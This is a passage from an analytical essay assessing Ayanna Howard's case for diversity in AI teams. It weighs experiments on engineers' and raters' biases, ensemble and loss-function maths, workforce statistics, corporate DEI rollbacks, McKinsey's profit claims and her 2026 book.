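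The result is weaker for Black and Latino engineers than for women. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or more than 100 people. Only about 5% were Black or Latino, or around 20 people split between four conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference for them. Checking for gender bias is also only a partial test for these engineers, because a Black engineer's experience might help more with racial bias.

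### Averaging across groups

The same experiment partly supported Howard. Engineers from the same demographic group, especially those of the same gender, tended to make similar prediction errors. Averaging two men's predictions therefore kept many of their shared errors. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions worked better, because the women's predictions were as accurate as the men's but had different errors.

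Howard and Isbell compare diverse leadership to ensemble methods in machine learning, which combine several different models so that their separate errors partly cancel. They note that such mixtures often do better than a set of models of the same kind.

The mathematics is short. Take *n* equally good models. Each has errors with variance *s*², which measures how widely the errors scatter, and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*², divided by *n*²:

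[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With invented correlations of 0.8 for similar models and 0.4 for different ones, the formula gives:

| Models averaged | Similar (*r* = 0.8) | Different (*r* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*² | *s*² |
| 2 | 0.9*s*² | 0.7*s*² |
| 10 | 0.82*s*² | 0.46*s*² |
| No limit | 0.8*s*² | 0.4*s*² |

Two different models beat any number of similar ones. Adding more people who make the same mistakes soon stops helping.

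However, the formula covers only errors that vary from model to model. If every model underrates women's maths scores by five points, the average does too, however different the models are otherwise. Cowgill and colleagues traced most of the bias to the training data, which engineers in the same condition shared, and the benefit they report from averaging is better predictive performance. This is a good argument for mixed teams as a way to improve accuracy, but a weaker one for them as a way to reduce bias, because averaging can't remove a bias that every model has picked up from the same data.

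The models also have to be about equally good. If the second model's errors had four times the variance of the first's and the correlation were still 0.4, a plain average of the two would have a variance of 1.65*s*², which is worse than using the first model alone.

The experiment partly supports the claim that a mixed group does better than a uniform one, showing an improvement in accuracy. It doesn't support the claim that individual women or minority engineers write less biased code.

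The experiment didn't test whether real teams behave like averages of their members' predictions. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the engineers never had to persuade each other. The engineers also didn't choose what to predict, which data to collect or what to check before release. Those decisions went wrong with PULSE, and Howard's argument is mostly about them. A team member who pointed out that the sample was missing half the population could have done more good than any averaging, but in this experiment she couldn't have gotten a new sample.

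### Whose ratings count

A more recent experiment varied the people who supply feedback to language models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven models on feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' scale.

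How they handled disagreement among raters, which occurred about 85% of the time, mattered more. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's verdict. Keeping every rating also supplies more training examples, but that probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Averaging the ratings cut toxicity by 0.229, even though it leaves only one verdict per answer, as a majority vote does. An average keeps some information about how strongly the outvoted raters felt, which a majority vote discards.

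The experiment studied raters rather than developers, and another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results. Models trained on white people's ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black people's ratings, but this may be because GPT-4o mini's standards were closer to those of the white raters. Still, the experiment shows that recruiting a varied group can achieve little if the procedure then lets the majority decide.

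### Whether presence brings power

The third premise has the same difficulty, because someone on the team can notice a problem and still lose the argument. The best-known case is Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, six months after her exchange with LeCun, although she and Google disagree about what happened.

Gebru had written a paper with five co-authors on the risks of large language models, including prejudice against some groups. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google employees. She didn't know who had objected, and she titled her reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", as WIRED (2021) reported. She offered to take her name off the paper if the company told her who had reviewed it and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also emailed a list for women at Google Brain,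 one of the company's AI research groups, and accused Google of silencing marginalised voices.

Google ended Gebru's employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said that the authors had submitted the paper without waiting for internal review, and that it ignored too much recent research on reducing bias and energy use. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

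On either account, co-leading the ethics team didn't give her the final say over her own paper. If Google's account is right, her paper faced a quality check that could have stopped any researcher's work. If hers is right, the company pushed her out while she was doing what Howard wants people in the room to do. The dispute was about publishing a paper, so it doesn't show whether she could have changed a product. She did have some influence afterwards. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Dean later announced changes to how Google reviews papers on sensitive topics.

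People outside a company can also force changes. VentureBeat credits Gender Shades with a major role in the 2020 decisions by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to halt or end sales of facial recognition to police. Buolamwini did that work at MIT and was not on the teams that built the products. She needed access to the software, a set of photographs that included enough dark-skinned women, and a public that would read the results.

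In Howard's example of campus cameras, the person who asks the awkward question would need some say in whether the college buys the cameras. As president of Spelman, Howard now has far more say in such decisions than most engineers do.

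## What she asks companies and individuals to do

Howard and Isbell wrote in their 2020 MIT Sloan Management Review column that AI researchers who learn of bias in a product take responsibility for fixing it. They want companies to respond to the shortage of Black people and women in AI in the same way. The column recommends taking differences seriously, diversifying leadership, and holding companies accountable, and it bases each recommendation on a comparison with machine learning.

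### Keeping people as well as hiring them

Diverse training data isn't enough by itself, because a learning system can treat an unusual example as a mistake and ignore it. Howard and Isbell think companies do much the same when they hire a few people from a minority and then disregard them because there are so few of them.

They define equality as giving everyone the same resources within an established process, and equity as watching what happens to people throughout the process and asking whether the process itself is fair. Howard gave The Robot Report an example from universities, which sometimes "throw grad students in and wait for people to bob up". Every student gets an adviser, but some need more help than others because of their backgrounds.

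This is why the column asks companies to work on retention and development as well as recruitment. Some simple arithmetic supports the advice. Suppose a company hires *h* Black employees a year and a fraction *a* of its Black employees leave each year. Their number stops changing when departures equal hires, which happens at *h*/*a*. With invented figures:

| Hired each year | Leaving each year | Number the company ends up with |
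|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 80 |
| 40 | 25% | 160 |
| 20 | 10% | 200 |

In this example, cutting departures to 10% does more than doubling recruitment.

West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), in *Discriminating Systems*, had already argued that better recruitment from schools and universities alone wouldn't fix the problem. They blamed harassment, unfair pay and tokenism for driving people out of AI or keeping them away. Their recommendations are more specific than the column's. For example, they ask companies to publish pay by race and gender for every role, and to extend pay and benefit goals to contract workers.

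### Leaders as gatekeepers

Howard and Isbell support their recommendation on leadership with the comparison to ensemble methods and an example from American schools. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, the share of Black teachers fell. Howard and Isbell draw "a direct line" from this decline to a drop in the number of Black pupils recommended for gifted programmes.

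The column gives no figures for either drop. A fair test would compare Black pupils who had Black teachers with Black pupils who had similar scores but non-Black teachers. Jason Grissom and Christopher Redding made this comparison with national data in *Discretion and Disproportionality* (2016), and found that Black pupils were less likely to enter gifted programmes, particularly in reading, when their teacher wasn't Black. That supports the mechanism, although their data come from long after desegregation.

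The example is better evidence about promotion than about products, because a teacher who recommends a pupil is judging a person, as a manager does when choosing whom to promote. An executive of any race may approve a face-recognition product without ever seeing its error rates.

### The loss function analogy

Howard and Isbell compare accountability to a loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model's predictions are. Training adjusts the model to reduce that score. They say a company that promises to become more diverse needs a similar measure of how far it is falling short, and a penalty when it does.

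The difficulty is that a penalty improves only what it measures, and this is also one of the ways bias gets into AI. Suppose 90% of the training examples come from group A and 10% from group B. A loss that averages over all the examples is then

*L* = 0.9*L*<sub>A</sub> + 0.1*L*<sub>B</sub>

where *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> are the average losses for the two groups. Reducing group A's loss by one point improves the total as much as reducing group B's by nine. If the model can't do both, training will usually favour group A. Engineers can give the groups equal weight, but only if someone has decided that group B's errors matter that much.

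Companies face the same choice of what to count. If the penalty depends on hiring, a company can avoid it by hiring more Black employees, even if they leave just as fast. If it depends on the share of the whole workforce, a company can raise that share without changing the teams that build AI. At Meta in 2022, for example, Black employees made up 4.9% of the US workforce but 2.4% of US technical staff, according to TPInsights' *Meta Releases 2022 Diversity Report, Company Still Falls Short*. Neither number measures whether anyone listened to those employees or whether Meta's products treated Black users any better.

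The column also doesn't say who would impose the penalty. Large technology companies had been publishing diversity figures since 2014, and Howard and Isbell complain that few had made much progress on ethnic diversity. So companies were measuring diversity but apparently faced little penalty for falling short. West and colleagues come closer to a working loss function by proposing to tie executives' incentives to the hiring and retention of underrepresented groups.

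### The workforce figures

According to the column, Black workers made up 2.5% of Google's "entire workforce" and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's. The same figures appear in an April 2019 report by West and colleagues, which cites Google's and Facebook's 2018 diversity reports and a 2019 Microsoft web page. The figures were therefore one to two years old when the column came out.

The column's figure for women, 22% of AI professionals worldwide, comes from the World Economic Forum's *Assessing Gender Gaps in Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2018. It covers people whose LinkedIn profiles show AI skills. The Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2023* put the share at about 30%, four percentage points more than in 2016. That implies about 26% in 2016, which is higher than the 22% the Forum had reported for 2018. The method must have changed, so the rise from 22% to 30% isn't a reliable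 measure of progress.

The companies' own later figures show more movement than the column's readers might have expected:

| Company | Black staff, 2020 column | Black staff in the US, latest figure | Women, latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.5% | 5.7% (2024 report) | 33.8% of US staff |
| Microsoft | 4% | 6.6% (2024 report) | 31.6% worldwide |
| Meta (Facebook) | 4% | About 4% (2023 workforce) | About 36% |

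The Google figures come from HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025) (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Microsoft's come from its *2024 Global Diversity & Inclusion Report*, and Meta's from Gazetteer SF's *DEI is dead in the water after Amazon, Meta decisions*. Meta's share of Black employees looks lower than the 4.9% in its 2022 report, but Gazetteer SF gives only a rounded number, so it's hard to say how much it fell.

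The Black share of Google's workforce more than doubled between its 2018 and 2024 reports, but it was still less than half the Black share of the US labour force, which is 13%. At the same pace, about half a percentage point a year, Google would need roughly another 14 years to reach 13%.

None of the racial figures are for AI teams specifically. The closest available comparison is Good Jobs First's table of professional employees, which excludes warehouse and shop workers but includes, for example, lawyers and accountants. In federal filings for 2022 (2021 for Meta), Black workers were 3% of these employees at Apple, 4.4% at Meta, 4.5% at Google's parent, Alphabet, 5.7% at Amazon and 7% at Microsoft. West and colleagues reported that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, much less than their share of all AI professionals at the time.

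### Companies that stopped publishing

HR Brew found that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia published diversity reports in 2025, but Google and Microsoft did not. Microsoft's communications chief said the company had "evolved beyond" a traditional report to "stories, videos, and insights". Stories can't replace the table above because they don't show whether the share of Black engineers has risen.

Meta cut back its diversity reporting more gradually. In 2023 it moved its diversity data into a general report on business practices and said it was "recalibrating" its goals after reducing its staff and its hiring (Meta, 2023). It last released figures in 2024, for its 2023 workforce. When Gazetteer SF asked about future releases, a spokesperson answered "TBD". UnHerd (2025) listed Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies that had stopped releasing diversity data.

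Governance Intelligence reports that Nvidia then removed diversity disclosures from its 2026 annual filing to investors. It also cites a study by the law firm Orrick, in which about 34% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 still used "DEI" or similar terms in recent annual filings, down from 90% in 2024. Many had reworded or shortened their disclosures rather than dropping them, so the information disclosed fell less than the use of these terms.

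Losing the data weakens Howard's recommendation on accountability more than losing the vocabulary does, because outsiders can't penalise a company for missing a target if they can't see the result.

### Diversity policy since 2025

The companies began cutting diversity programmes before federal policy changed. Meta and Google cut some in 2023. Amazon told staff in December 2024 that it was winding down "outdated programs and materials", and Meta ended its main diversity programmes in January 2025, before Donald Trump returned to office. In an internal memo, Meta cited legal and political changes, including a recent Supreme Court decision.

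Federal policy then added much more pressure. On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to end their own diversity programmes. An order the next day revoked a 1965 rule that required federal contractors to take affirmative action. It also required agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. The order didn't define those programmes, so cautious organisations had a reason to close lawful ones too.

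Two weeks later, Google told employees it would no longer have "aspirational goals" for representation, according to Bloomberg's *Google Ends Diversity Goals for Its Workforce in Trump Era* (2025). TechRepublic's *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion Hiring Goals* reported that Alphabet also removed a sentence from its annual filing about building a workforce "representative of the users we serve". Alphabet had included that sentence, which was close to Howard's own argument, every year since 2021.

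Ohio went further with its public universities while Howard was dean of engineering at Ohio State. In February 2025, Ohio State announced that it would close its Office of Diversity and Inclusion. A month later, Governor Mike DeWine signed Senate Bill 1, which bans diversity offices and most diversity training at the state's public universities. The law doesn't apply to Spelman, a private college in Georgia, but the federal conditions apply to any college that takes federal grants.

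### Whether diversity raises profits

Howard and Isbell also appeal to companies' self-interest. They write that "report after report" has found that companies with less gender and ethnic diversity are less likely to have above-average profits. They don't name the reports in their text, but the wording closely resembles a finding in *Delivering through Diversity*, a 2018 study by the consulting firm McKinsey. It reported that companies in the bottom quarter for both gender and ethnic diversity were 29% less likely than the others to achieve above-average profitability.

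McKinsey has published four such studies, which compare large companies by the makeup of their executive teams. In 2015, the most ethnically diverse quarter of companies were 35% more likely than the least diverse quarter to beat their industry's median financial returns. By 2023 the figure was 39%. For gender diversity, it rose from 15% to 39% over the same period. These percentages are ratios, so the differences can sound larger than they are. If 43 of every 100 companies in the least diverse quarter beat the median, "35% more likely" means that about 58 of every 100 in the most diverse quarter do.

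Jeremiah Green and John Hand (2024) tried to reproduce the result for race and ethnicity in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*. McKinsey doesn't publish its list of companies, so they used the companies in the S&P 500 at the end of 2019. They recorded the race and ethnicity of each company's executives in mid-2020 and calculated diversity with McKinsey's formula. They found no statistically significant relationship between diversity and profit margins for 2015 to 2019. They also found none for sales growth, gross margin, return on assets, return on equity or shareholder returns.

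They also criticised McKinsey for testing profits from the years before it recorded who the executives were. Even a strong correlation could therefore mean that profitable companies later hire more diverse executives, perhaps because they can afford to compete for them.

McKinsey has stood by its findings, though it warned in its 2015 report that correlation isn't causation. Green and Hand's test covers only American companies and doesn't examine gender, and a result that isn't significant doesn't prove there is no effect. But Howard's column presents the link as something companies have "long known", and an unproven possibility can't support that claim. The column also applies the claim to whole workforces, whereas McKinsey studied leaders. The profit argument is the weakest part of the column. It is also risky for Howard to rely on, because a company that adopts diversity to make money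 has a reason to drop it if profits don't follow.

The column has another business argument, which doesn't depend on McKinsey. A company whose staff don't resemble its customers may release a product that fails publicly for some customers, who may then leave. That is plausible for a consumer app but less so for face recognition sold to police, because the people it misidentifies aren't the customers.

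### What she asks individuals to do

In her late-2020 interview with The Robot Report, Howard recommended "small, daily actions" people could take to retrain themselves. One was to switch Siri to a male voice, which she offered as a lesson for everyone. Switching costs nothing, but it is unknown whether it changes how anyone treats women.

Howard also had advice for someone who is the only woman on her team and expects colleagues to interrupt her. Howard suggested that she write down three things she wants to say, raise her hand and interrupt. She said this would be uncomfortable at first but would get easier. The advice is practical, but it leaves the work to the person being interrupted, and a team leader could do more by stopping the interruptions.

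She told engineers to leave their comfort zones and work with user-experience designers, who study how people use a product. "Be the one to know nothing and retrain," she said. This may be her most useful suggestion for a team that can't change its members soon, because designers who watch a varied group of users can find failures that nobody on the team would have encountered.

Howard is also a founding member of Black in Robotics, a group that promotes diversity in the robotics industry. She discussed the group on The Robot Report's podcast with Monroe Kennedy III, a Stanford engineer and her co-author on the 2020 Science Robotics article. By the end of 2020, the group had set up a Boston chapter and held events around IROS, a large robotics conference. Some were for students and mid-career roboticists, and others covered how colleagues could be allies and how computer scientists could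 retrain in robotics. A few companies had asked the group how to become more diverse. Howard said the group was also developing ideas for dealing with ageism, and that Latinos were underrepresented in the field.

In the same interview she warned companies that "regulations are coming for AI" if they didn't deal with accountability themselves. She pointed to facial recognition, which some cities had banned only three or four years after cases of harm first appeared. She was right about the European Union, whose AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a duty to check the training data of high-risk systems for bias. She didn't foresee that the US government would put pressure on companies' diversity programmes instead.

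### *Rebooting the Machines*

Howard's new book, *Rebooting the Machines*, came out on 10 November 2026, according to NetGalley (2026), and is addressed to everyone, not only developers. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by Woodslane, Howard argues that AI has no "moral center" of its own and that most developers have no training in ethics. She says the public therefore has to decide what it values and which choices by machines are good enough, and then make sure that developers build those values in. Howard has long been an optimist about AI, but she now thinks it is tilting towards dystopia.

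In People of Color in Tech's *AI Experts’ New Book Explores How Everyone Can Benefit From AI* (2026), Howard says that AI that ignores the diversity of human cultures will probably make old inequalities worse. She calls for "collective action", in which individuals, organisations and policymakers speak up when a system seems biased or leaves people out.

In 2020 Howard had told The Robot Report that bias was the designer's responsibility. Her newer position, that the public shares this responsibility, is compatible with that, since the public can demand changes that only designers can make. But it places more responsibility on people who have less information. Someone rejected by a hiring program sees one decision and usually can't tell whether the program rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. Finding out requires access to the program's results and the kind of audit by combined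 groups that she described in 2021. Sharing responsibility also makes it easier for a company to blame its users.

Howard also warns against fear of AI. She argues that if the public is afraid, governments and companies "will just stop telling us about it", and a small group will make the decisions in secret. This is a reasonable worry, but the city bans on facial recognition that she mentioned in 2020 are evidence against it as a general rule, because public alarm there led to open restrictions.

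In her June 2026 interview with Dalton, Howard said she wants this wider participation at Spelman to include students who become developers, as well as mathematicians and scientists who can build AI tools for their own fields. This would spread technical skill among people who might otherwise only use AI or complain about it. Howard says on her website that all her proceeds from the book will fund scholarships for Spelman students.

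Most of the early praise for the book comes through its publisher. Its endorsers include Kate Crawford, who co-wrote *Discriminating Systems*, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In a review that the publisher quotes, *Library Journal* called it a "solid work" and a "rallying call" in the fight for equality. Geoff Bennett interviewed Howard about the book on 27 November in PBS News' *Exploring an AI reboot and the ethics that surround it* (2026), a segment on the ethics of AI in drones, robots and other machines.
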